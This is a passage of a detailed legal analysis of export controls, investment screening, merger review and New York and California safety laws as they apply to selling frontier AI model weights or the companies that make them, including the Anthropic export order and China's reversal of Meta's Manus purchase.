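Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone on the same day. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The original order still applied to Fable 5 until the government withdrew it on 30 June.

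The exemption worked like a small approval procedure, in which officials agreed to a list of recipients for one model. The government didn't publish its criteria for the list, and companies it left off had no stated way to appeal.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

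The second ground fitted the order poorly. The regulation covers a short list of countries, while the letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS real grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

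### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic's customers used the models as a service and never received the weights, so the dispute was about whether the company had exported anything. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud industry had relied on. In these, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the provider handed over no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 BIS rule, under which briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology.

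Another objection concerns what Lutnick's letter controlled. Mayer Brown notes that the letter controlled whole models for the first time, whereas the 2025 rule controlled weights. Under the export rules, technology has to be information needed to make or use a controlled item, and the letter didn't identify any such item.

The government hasn't set out a full legal defence, but a Harvard Law Review essay expects it to rely on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic had itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek were copying its models' abilities this way, so the government could argue that access to a model amounts to release. The essay responds by comparing model access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original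 source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access a release.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the essay cites, has raised the possibility that an individual answer from the model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The provider clearly releases each answer to the user, so nobody would have to prove that access is a release. But Lutnick had restricted the models rather than particular answers, and most customer questions have nothing to do with controlled items.

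A Harvard Law Review essay also considers sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The essay finds sanctions law an even weaker basis than the export rules.

On this evidence, the critics have the stronger argument about access, mainly because BIS had told companies for years that remote use wasn't an export. But their main objection doesn't help a seller of weights. If Alder sends the file to Cedar in France, the file leaves the country and Cedar has the whole model. A letter forbidding that sale would be much easier to defend than the one to Anthropic, although Alder could still dispute whether the weights are technology and whether the risk was real.

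If a court treated weights as object-code software rather than as technology, giving them to a foreign engineer in California would not be a deemed export. Weights resemble object code in that a machine runs them and no person can usefully read them. BIS settled the question in 2025 by classifying weights as technology under 4E091, but the repeal of that entry reopened it.

### The lawsuit and the missing statute

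The courts didn't decide any of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion had built its product with Fable 5, and the shutdown cut off its developers in Canada. The complaint argues that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the judge to set the order aside.

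Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, saying that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. The order was withdrawn before the case could test that. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims. The government can therefore try the same approach again, and the next company will have no ruling from this case to rely on.

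Congress could settle the question of access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled items. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. BIS had lobbied for it. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks this power today, but the bill is only modest evidence of that, because an agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has. The bill would affect Anthropic's customers more than a buyer of weights, because existing export rules already fit a file that crosses the border.

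### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS acted on remote access to chips without waiting for Congress. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting time on the most advanced American AI chips, which they couldn't lawfully buy, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

Under the new rule, anyone exporting such chips needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips serving those companies. That is less than half the 26.9 million units a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive under its exception for small orders. Linked data centres count together, so an operator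 can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS counts the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement.

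WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this, since the agency had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. According to National Law Review, BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies through third countries has been illegal since 2023. The chip rule still has a more conventional legal basis than the letter to Anthropic, because chips are physical items that the regulations already cover, and most of the new requirement applies to exporting or transferring them.

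The rule partly substitutes for controls on selling the weights themselves, because a Chinese company that obtained a closed American model would find it harder to rent enough chips abroad to serve many users. The rule would have little effect on a buyer that needed only a few machines or already had its own.

### A sale inside the United States

Suppose Alder sells its weights to Birch, Americans own both companies, and the file moves from a data centre in Virginia to one in Texas. The sale isn't an export, because the file stays in the country. It isn't a re-export or an in-country transfer either, because those involve items already abroad. Nor is it a deemed export, because no foreign person receives the weights. Alder therefore normally needs no licence from BIS, and the export rules don't require it to report the sale to BIS, regardless of how capable the model is or how well Birch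 guards its servers.

Category 4E091 required a licence for every foreign destination but put no condition on a sale between two American companies, so it wouldn't have changed this. BIS had also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country from the deemed-export requirement, which could otherwise have applied to any foreign nationals among Birch's engineers.

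An is-informed letter can extend controls further into domestic business, as one did in June when it affected Anthropic's foreign employees. If BIS had sent Alder a similar letter, Alder would probably have needed a licence to give the weights to Birch's foreign engineers. But BIS would first have had to know about the model and decide it was dangerous, and even then it would have had no power over a buyer that shared the weights only with American staff.

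A sale to a foreign-owned buyer doesn't necessarily need a licence. According to the Harvard Law Review, the regulations count companies as foreign if they aren't incorporated in the United States. A Brazilian group's Delaware subsidiary would therefore seem to be a domestic buyer, although separate rules on foreign investment may apply when such a group buys an American company.

In 2025, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains, BIS warned American cloud providers about part of this problem. If a provider trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights, the subsidiary could later send them to its parent. BIS told providers to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model, but that warning depended on category 4E091, which has since been repealed.

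Once Birch has a copy, it can export the weights under the same rules as Alder. A letter to Alder wouldn't stop Birch, so BIS would have to write to Birch as well, and BIS may not know that Birch has a copy.

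## When does buying an AI company, or only its assets, need clearance?

A buyer may need government clearance to take over an AI company even if the weights never cross a border. National-security authorities ask who will control the company, and competition authorities ask whether the deal will weaken competition. Legislators wrote both kinds of law mainly for purchases of whole businesses, so a buyer who takes only the weights usually has fewer obligations. The United Kingdom requires advance clearance for many purchases of AI companies but not for asset purchases. The US foreign-investment committee may have no power over a bare licence.

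### Companies and assets under the UK Act

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 treats buying a company differently from buying only its assets. According to the UK government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, buyers of certain companies must notify the government and wait for clearance, while buyers of assets can choose whether to notify it. The government can review either kind of deal and then clear it, attach conditions, block it or unwind it. The Act has applied to both British and foreign buyers since 4 January 2022.

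Notification is mandatory if the company carries on a listed activity in the UK, in one of 17 sensitive areas that include AI, and the buyer's share of its stock or votes crosses one of three lines:

- from 25 per cent or less to more than 25 per cent
- from 50 per cent or less to more than 50 per cent
- from less than 75 per cent to 75 per cent or more

If Birch bought 30 per cent of Alder, it would have to notify the government. It could usually then raise its stake to 45 per cent without notifying again, but not to 60 per cent. Birch would also have to notify if it acquired enough votes to pass or block a class of shareholder resolutions by itself. A smaller stake that only gave Birch material influence over Alder's policy would not need notification, though the government could still review it.

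A notifiable purchase completed without clearance is legally void. The buyer also risks criminal penalties, or a fine of up to 5 per cent of its global turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater.

The Act's definition of an asset includes ideas, information and techniques with economic value. The guidance doesn't mention model weights, but they clearly fit that description. An acquisition occurs when someone gains a right or interest that lets them use the asset, or control its use, to a greater extent than before. Birch would therefore acquire an asset if it bought a copy of Alder's weights or took an ordinary licence to run them, even though Alder kept its own copy and all its other rights.

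If the government reasonably suspects that such a deal poses a risk to national security, it can "call in" the deal for a full assessment. If nobody has told the government about the deal, it can do this only within six months of learning of it and within five years of completion.

The Act also covers some assets abroad, including intellectual property if its owner uses it for activities in the UK or to supply people there. On that wording, the government could call in a sale of weights between two American companies if the seller used the model to serve British customers, though enforcing an order against them would be harder. Notification is mandatory for the purchase of a company only if the company itself carries on a listed activity in the UK. Buying an American developer with a London research laboratory could therefore require clearance, but buying one that only sold to British customers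 from abroad would not.

### How the UK review works

Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment lasts up to 30 working days, which the government can extend by 45, and further with the buyer's agreement. Time spent waiting for information that officials demand during the assessment doesn't count toward these limits. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) gives the median times for the year to March 2026.

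| Stage | Legal limit | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the notification | No fixed limit | 11 working days if mandatory, 13 if voluntary |
| Initial review | 30 working days | 29 if mandatory, 30 if voluntary |
| Full assessment ending in clearance | 30 working days, or 75 if extended, not counting pauses | 47 working days, including pauses |
| Full assessment ending in conditions or a block | The same | 97 working days, including pauses |

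A mandatory notification that ended in conditions or a block would take 137 working days, or more than six months, if every stage took the median time. The first stage has become slower. In July 2026, the government dropped its target of accepting notifications within five working days, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* (2026).

Nobody may complete a notifiable purchase of a company before clearance. But if Birch voluntarily notifies a purchase of weights, it may complete the deal while officials are still reviewing the notification, and Alder could send the weights the same day. The government can stop this with an interim order, and the guidance lists preventing a transfer of assets as one use of such an order. The government can issue one only after calling the deal in, so officials who feared a quick transfer would have to call it in at once instead of using their 30 days.

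Clearance is final unless somebody gave the government false or misleading information. If researchers later found that a model could do something dangerous, the government couldn't reopen its clearance of the sale for that reason. It could still call in a resale, because that would be a new acquisition.

A liquidator who takes control of a bankrupt company's shares in another business may have to notify that appointment, whereas the Act generally doesn't treat an administrator as holding the company's rights. Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* (2026) reports that ministers plan to exempt some insolvency appointments from mandatory notification. A liquidator who sold only the weights would not have to notify the sale, because it would be an asset sale. The government says it can decide faster whether to call in a deal for a company in financial distress, but only in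 exceptional circumstances.

### What the UK government has reviewed and blocked

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It reviewed 1,220 that year and cleared 95.6 per cent of them without calling them in. Dechert counts 1,135 of the notifications received as mandatory and 147 as voluntary. The other 42 were requests to validate purchases that buyers had already completed without permission.

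Officials called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders, eight of which allowed the deal with conditions. Buyers associated with China accounted for 2 per cent of accepted notifications but 30 per cent of call-ins. British buyers were involved in five of the nine orders, so domestic buyers can face government intervention too.

Officials can also review deals that nobody notified. Six of the 60 called-in deals were of this kind, and A&O Shearman reports that three of the nine orders concerned such deals. But officials first have to learn of the deal, and a sale of weights would be among the harder ones to notice, because two private companies can transfer a file without announcing it, changing a share register or moving any staff.

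The government has also been lenient with buyers who break the duty to notify. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government identified 42 potential offences during the year and imposed no penalties. It asked the companies to show they had taken steps to avoid a repetition.

Asset deals are prominent among the few deals that the government has blocked outright. The first deal it blocked under the Act was a licence agreement that would have let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company, use the University of Manchester's SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensor technology to develop, manufacture and sell products. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (20 July 2022) prevented the company from acquiring the intellectual property. It found that the technology had both civilian and military uses, that it could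 be used to build defence capabilities, and that the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the buyer.

The university would have remained the owner, and the buyer wasn't acquiring any part of the university. According to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022), the deal fell outside mandatory notification for this reason, and the government learned of it through a voluntary notification. A seller less interested in official approval might have completed the deal without notifying the government.

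The only outright block in the year to March 2026 was also an asset case, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026). Versarien, a British company working with the material graphene, planned a joint venture with a Chinese company, Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology. The UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025) prohibited the Chinese company and the joint venture from acquiring or using Versarien's assets for making and applying graphene. The order included assets that Versarien could access through its contacts in British industry and universities. The government said it was concerned about the security of the know-how and intellectual property.

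The government can also approve licences with conditions. In 2026 it allowed Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company, to acquire rights to patent applications and know-how from the University of Birmingham. Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026) reports that the technology concerned advanced semiconductor manufacturing, and that the parties must tell the government when they exercise certain rights under the licence.

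These cases show that British ministers treat intellectual property as a possible security risk even when the organisation behind it is not being sold. They are weaker evidence on whether asset deals are riskier than company purchases, because there have been so few blocks. In both the Manchester and Versarien cases, the government acted before the deal was complete. It has also reversed completed purchases, but that can be slow. In 2024 it ordered Chinese investors to give up the chip company FTDI, and it did not approve a new buyer until 2026.

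### The narrower AI definition

The notification regulations in force cover companies that develop AI for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. They contain no threshold for computing power or capability. They probably cover a frontier developer, because its models can do cyber security work, but they also cover many much smaller companies.

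In March 2026, the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) proposed to focus the rules on companies that create or modify AI systems. The rules would no longer cover companies that only use AI in routine business or run a system licensed from somebody else. Some of those consulted had asked for a threshold based on computing power, which would have made it easier to separate frontier developers from other companies, but the government's planned changes don't include one.

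According to the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, the existing rules apply until the government lays the new regulations before Parliament and they come into force. The government had not yet laid them when Mondaq described the regime in September 2026, but expected to later that year.

The exclusion for licensed systems could affect transfers of weights. Suppose that Birch licenses a frontier model from Alder, stores the file on its own servers and uses the model without altering it. If a third company then buys Birch, it gains control of a copy of the weights. But the purchase might not need notification because of the model, since the planned test depends on what a company does with AI rather than whose weights it holds, and Birch neither created nor modified an AI system. The result will depend on the final wording,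 and the government could still call in the purchase.

The responsible minister has also changed and is now Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he moved the unit that handles these reviews from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Mondaq expects little difference for most deals, but notes that the business department is responsible for industrial policy.

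### The US committee on foreign investment

In the United States, national-security review of company purchases applies only when the buyer is foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It can also review some minority investments in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can negotiate conditions with the parties, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell what it bought.

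CFIUS looks beyond where a buyer is registered, so it treats a Brazilian group's Delaware subsidiary as foreign. It has no power over a purchase by Birch, whose owners are American at every level, however dangerous the model is.

Whether CFIUS can review an asset-only sale depends mainly on whether the assets count as a "US business", which the regulations define as any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States. In one of the regulations' examples, a foreign company buys an empty warehouse, which isn't a US business. If the company also takes over the staff, customer list, equipment and stock-management software used to run the warehouse, it has bought a US business, and CFIUS can review the deal.

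By analogy, a foreign company that bought only a copy of Alder's weights would probably be treated like the buyer of the empty warehouse. One that also took Alder's customer contracts, its serving software and the engineers who run the model would have bought a business. Cases in between are harder. If Alder sold the weights with a brand name and a list of subscribers but no staff, the lawyers would have to argue about whether the package could operate as a business. The analogy may understate what a buyer can do with the weights alone, because they need fewer people to run them than a warehouse does.

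The law sets no minimum deal size. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up assets it had bought from the American company EMCORE in 2024 for about $3 million. Those assets made up a working chip business, so we can infer little from the order about a sale of intellectual property alone. But it shows that a buyer can't avoid CFIUS just by buying assets instead of shares, and that a completed purchase can remain at risk for years.

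If Alder only licenses a foreign company to run Alder's weights, control of Alder's business doesn't change, so the ordinary test isn't met. Congress considered closing this gap with a bill that Senator John Cornyn introduced in 2017. It would have let CFIUS review arrangements, including joint ventures, in which an American critical-technology company gave a foreign person both intellectual property and related support. Technology companies objected that export controls already covered such arrangements. The law Congress passed in 2018 left out the provision and strengthened export controls instead.

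That division of labour made sense as long as the export rules covered the technology. Now that the Commerce Department has repealed category 4E091, neither system routinely reviews the licensing of the most capable closed weights to a foreign company. The department can still intervene with an is-informed letter, or under its rules on particular recipients and uses.

### When parties have to file with CFIUS

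Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Companies file because CFIUS can open a review of an uncleared deal long after it closes. A short filing, called a declaration, starts a 30-day assessment. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation. If the case then goes to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

Filing is mandatory in two situations. The first is when a buyer in which a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent takes at least 25 per cent of a sensitive US business. The second depends on export law. Suppose that Cedar, the French company, wants to buy Alder. If Alder would need a US licence to export any of its critical technology to Cedar, or to anyone holding at least 25 per cent of the votes in Cedar, and no exemption applies, the parties must file at least 30 days before completion. This applies even if Alder plans no such export.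 The maximum penalty for failing to file in time is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

"Critical technology" mainly means items the government has put on its control lists for security reasons. Because 4E091 was repealed, a developer's closed weights no longer trigger a mandatory filing by themselves, although other things it makes, such as certain encryption products, might. CFIUS can still review Cedar's purchase of Alder, but the parties have more freedom to decide whether to notify it.

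An is-informed letter could restore the duty to file for deals involving a single developer. The definition of critical technology includes emerging technologies controlled under the Export Control Reform Act, and Lutnick cited the Act's provision on those technologies in his letter to Anthropic. While the letter was in force, a foreign buyer of a stake in Anthropic would have had reason to file on that ground. It is uncertain whether a letter to one company is enough to place a technology in this class.

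### China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

The clearest example of a government undoing a completed purchase of an AI company is China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as web research and writing reports. Its founders started it in China and moved its headquarters and core team from Beijing to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it had agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion. It completed the purchase on 29 December, well before China's review ended.

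On 27 April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that it required the parties "to withdraw the acquisition transaction". The authorities also had leverage to enforce the decision. Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* (2026) reports that in March they had barred two of the three co-founders from leaving the country.

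The commission acted under China's system for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds. Rules issued in 2020 require foreign investors to notify the authorities before gaining control of companies in certain sensitive fields, including important information technology. The rules cover purchases of assets as well as shares. If the authorities prohibit an investment that has already taken place, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the previous situation. China's commerce ministry had also said in January that it would examine the deal under the country's rules on technology exports.

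Those rules cover investment in China, but by then Manus was based in Singapore. China evidently considered the purchase subject to its rules because of the company's origins and remaining connections. Barchart concludes that Chinese-origin technology and staff remain under Beijing's jurisdiction wherever the company is registered, but one decision is not enough to establish that. A developer with founders, staff or earlier research in China would still be unwise to assume that a foreign headquarters exempts a sale from Chinese review.

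Barchart reports that, to separate the two companies, Meta put up a data barrier, shut Manus staff out of its internal systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus tools for internal work. Meta's staff were told in a memo to move existing projects from Manus onto Meta's own systems. On 11 August, Manus said that it would soon be independent again, and that some user data created since the purchase had to be deleted to satisfy regulators. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) adds that the founders have taken back control and that users got a portal for restoring their data.

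The money was harder to sort out because Meta had already paid early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent. The founders explored raising about $1 billion from outside investors to help buy the company back. In September, China Money Network described the company's future ownership as unresolved and mentioned Tencent as a possible largest shareholder.

None of these accounts mentions anyone checking Meta's systems for remaining copies of Manus's code, or explains how the companies dealt with what Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime. The barrier could stop further exchanges, and deleting user data removed one identifiable category of files, but neither step shows that Meta kept nothing.

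The Manus case is also an imperfect guide to buying frontier weights. The company said in 2025 that it built its agent on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude and modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so its value lay largely in the surrounding software and the team.

### Merger control

Competition authorities can review a purchase even when the buyer and seller are from the same country. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of purchases above $133.9 million (the 2026 threshold), subject to further tests and exemptions. The parties must normally wait 30 days before completing the deal, or longer if the authorities demand more information.

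The Act covers purchases of assets as well as shares. If Alder assigned all its rights in a valuable model to Birch, the parties would probably have to notify. The FTC has long treated some exclusive licences as asset purchases too, a practice it developed mainly for patents. It doesn't treat non-exclusive licences this way, so Alder could license the same weights to five companies for a billion dollars each without a merger filing, as long as none of them got exclusive rights or a stake in Alder.

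Companies don't have to notify the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger, but the CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control and the parties are large enough in the UK, measured by turnover or share of supply. Mondaq reports that in 2025–26 the CMA's discussions before formal notification averaged 57 working days and its first-phase investigations averaged 29. A second phase can last 24 weeks or more.

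A buyer can acquire an enterprise without buying a company. In a 2015 case, the UK Supreme Court considered Eurotunnel's purchase of ships and other assets from SeaFrance, a ferry operator that had gone into liquidation. Many of SeaFrance's former staff returned to run the ferries. The court agreed that Eurotunnel could have acquired an enterprise, even though SeaFrance had stopped trading months before, because the assets and staff together gave it more than it could have assembled by buying ships and recruiting crews on the open market.

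The same reasoning could apply to a bankrupt AI developer whose weights and engineers end up with one buyer. A buyer that acquired only the weights could argue more strongly that it had not acquired an enterprise. The CMA might reply that nobody can assemble a particular frontier model from parts on the open market, but it would still have to show that the buyer had acquired some business activity.

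Merger law also has a narrower purpose than national-security review. An authority can block a purchase because it would raise prices or remove a rival, but ordinarily not because the buyer has poor server security. UK ministers can intervene in some mergers on other public-interest grounds and can create new ones, but no existing ground covers the safety of AI models. According to Mondaq, the culture secretary was willing to create one for streaming services in 2026.

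### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of the company's staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and other intellectual property, and reportedly paid about $650 million in total. Formally, the deal consisted of employment contracts and an ordinary licence. Microsoft bought no shares in Inflection, which continued as a separate company with a new business.

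In September 2024, the CMA found that Microsoft had acquired at least part of Inflection's activities, because Microsoft had taken on the team with its know-how and could use the intellectual property the team had worked on. The CMA could therefore review the arrangement as a merger.

The CMA then cleared the deal without a second-phase investigation because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK use and had failed to build and keep a large audience. Competitors didn't regard its emotionally attuned style as an important advantage. Inflection was also a minor supplier of the underlying models, and Microsoft faced stronger rivals in supplying them.

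Germany's competition authority took a similar view in November 2024. It said that hiring almost all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology amounted to a merger, but that it couldn't review the deal because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

The CMA's finding on jurisdiction makes it harder to disguise an organisational transfer as a licence. Its competition analysis shows that merger control has little to do with misuse. A struggling developer with few customers may still own the weights of a dangerous model, and the weaker its business is, the easier the purchase is to clear.

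The CMA has been less willing to find a merger when the investor doesn't take over the team. In September 2024 it decided that it couldn't review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the parties' combined share of supply were too low. In November it found that Google's partnership with Anthropic hadn't given Google material influence over the company. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but hadn't since moved up to a controlling position, so there was no new merger to review. These partnerships included investments, computing power and rights to distribute or use models. Such an arrangement can give a large company extensive access to a model without creating a merger that the CMA can review.

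American companies have repeated the hiring-and-licensing structure, and the original company survived each time. Amazon hired the founders of Adept and licensed its technology in June 2024. Google did much the same with Character.AI two months later. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from the chip designer Groq and hired its chief executive and other leading staff.

US authorities have looked into these deals but haven't settled how the law applies. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the FTC was seeking information about Amazon's deal with Adept, and Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's arrangement with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review. By then, neither agency had publicly challenged one in court.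 They can sue even if no filing was required, because the ban on anticompetitive purchases doesn't depend on the duty to notify.

If a foreign company tried the same structure, hiring the engineers wouldn't be an acquisition under the UK Act, but taking a licence to the model would, so the government could call in the licence. CFIUS would have to decide whether the staff and the licence together amounted to a US business. The warehouse example suggests they could, especially if customers moved as well.

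### The regimes side by side

The table compares the rules for a developer with operations in the relevant country. "Foreign" and "domestic" describe the buyer's relation to that country.

| Regime | Asset-only sale | Organisational transfer | Domestic buyer | Foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK national-security review | Notification voluntary; government can call in, block or unwind | Clearance mandatory in listed sectors above the ownership thresholds; others can be called in | Covered | Covered by the same rules |
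| CFIUS (US) | Covered only if the assets amount to a US business; a bare licence probably isn't | Covered if the buyer gains control, as are some minority stakes; filing mandatory in certain cases | Not covered | Covered, including a foreign group's US subsidiary |
| China's investment review | Purchases of a Chinese company's assets covered | Covered; notification mandatory in sensitive fields if the buyer gains control | Not covered | Covered |
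| US merger control | Assignment and some exclusive licences need a filing above the value threshold; an ordinary licence doesn't | Filing mandatory above the value threshold, with exemptions | Covered | Covered, with some exemptions for foreign deals |
| UK merger control | Covered only if the assets amount to an enterprise | Covered above turnover or share-of-supply thresholds; notification voluntary | Covered | Covered |

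The sale of a copy to a domestic buyer faces the fewest requirements. If Alder sells Birch a copy of its weights with a non-exclusive right to use them, and both are American, CFIUS has no power over the buyer and the parties probably don't have to make a merger filing. If both companies are British, they still don't have to notify anyone, but the government can call in the sale for review up to five years later, when Birch may already have had the weights for years.

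## Who carries the safety duties after a model is sold?

American laws on frontier AI safety place most duties on the company that trained the model. If Alder sells only its weights to Birch, which has never trained a model, Birch probably takes on few or none of those duties. If Birch buys all of Alder, Alder keeps its duties under the new owner. New York's legislature passed a rule in 2025 that would have moved the duties to some buyers of weights, but dropped it the following year.

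### The clause New York dropped

New York's law on frontier models is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The 2025 bill, as the legislature first printed it, would have let a seller pass on its duties by transferring full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and keeping none. The recipient would then have had to meet the Act's requirements, because "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer." The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the same clause in the version lawmakers passed in June 2025.

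As the buyer, Birch would have taken on substantial duties. A large developer needed a written safety and security protocol before deploying a model, and could not deploy one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The early text defined "deploy" to include using the model, so these rules would have covered Birch even if only its own staff used the weights. Birch would also have had to tell the state within 72 hours about any theft of the weights that increased the risk of critical harm.

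However, the clause applied only to a complete assignment. If Alder had sold a copy, or assigned everything except its own right to run the model, Birch would have received the weights but Alder would have kept the duties. The parties could therefore have chosen who carried the duties by changing one term of the contract.

The clause covered transfers by any "person", not only universities, though Baker McKenzie presents it as a limit on the bill's exemption for universities. Under that exemption, a university could have trained a model for academic research without becoming a large developer. If the university then assigned the model to a company, the clause would have made the company responsible.

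Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the earlier text. The new definition of a large developer has no clause about recipients.

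### Renewing a disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, the final law, the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, after any material change, and "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

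The section requires registration rather than approval. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, but the section doesn't let it refuse a statement or stop a transfer, and doesn't require the parties to wait. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* calls this a "registration-style disclosure program" and notes that California has no equivalent.

The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and contacts, and lists its owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, or did in the past five years. If the developer is publicly traded, it must name only owners of 50 per cent or more. These details are useful when somebody buys the company. But if Alder assigns its weights to Birch, Alder's renewed statement could be identical to the old one, because the section doesn't require it to name the buyer or describe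 how the buyer will protect them. The office could add these requirements itself, since it decides what the statement must contain.

The section also doesn't specify who renews the statement after a sale. The duty more likely falls on Alder, because the statement is Alder's and Birch may not be a large frontier developer. Selling a copy may not trigger renewal, since Alder still owns the model.

A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for later ones. The 2025 version would have allowed $10 million and $30 million for violations of its transparency requirements.

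### A buyer that trained nothing

New York and California both define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, including the duty to publish a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers.

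Neither definition mentions buying, owning or holding a model. Birch did not train a model, so neither law's wording makes it a frontier developer, even if it has billions of dollars in revenue and runs one of the world's most capable models. This is an interpretation of the two texts, not a court ruling or a regulator's stated position.

If the reading is right, Birch can put the model into service without publishing a safety framework or a transparency report, and it has no duty to report a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves steal Birch's copy and use it in an attack that kills somebody. Both laws require a frontier developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but Alder, which trained the model, could argue that a model it has sold outright is no longer its own. Alder also may not know about the theft.

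The table shows who would be responsible for the model after each kind of deal, assuming that Birch has never trained a frontier model.

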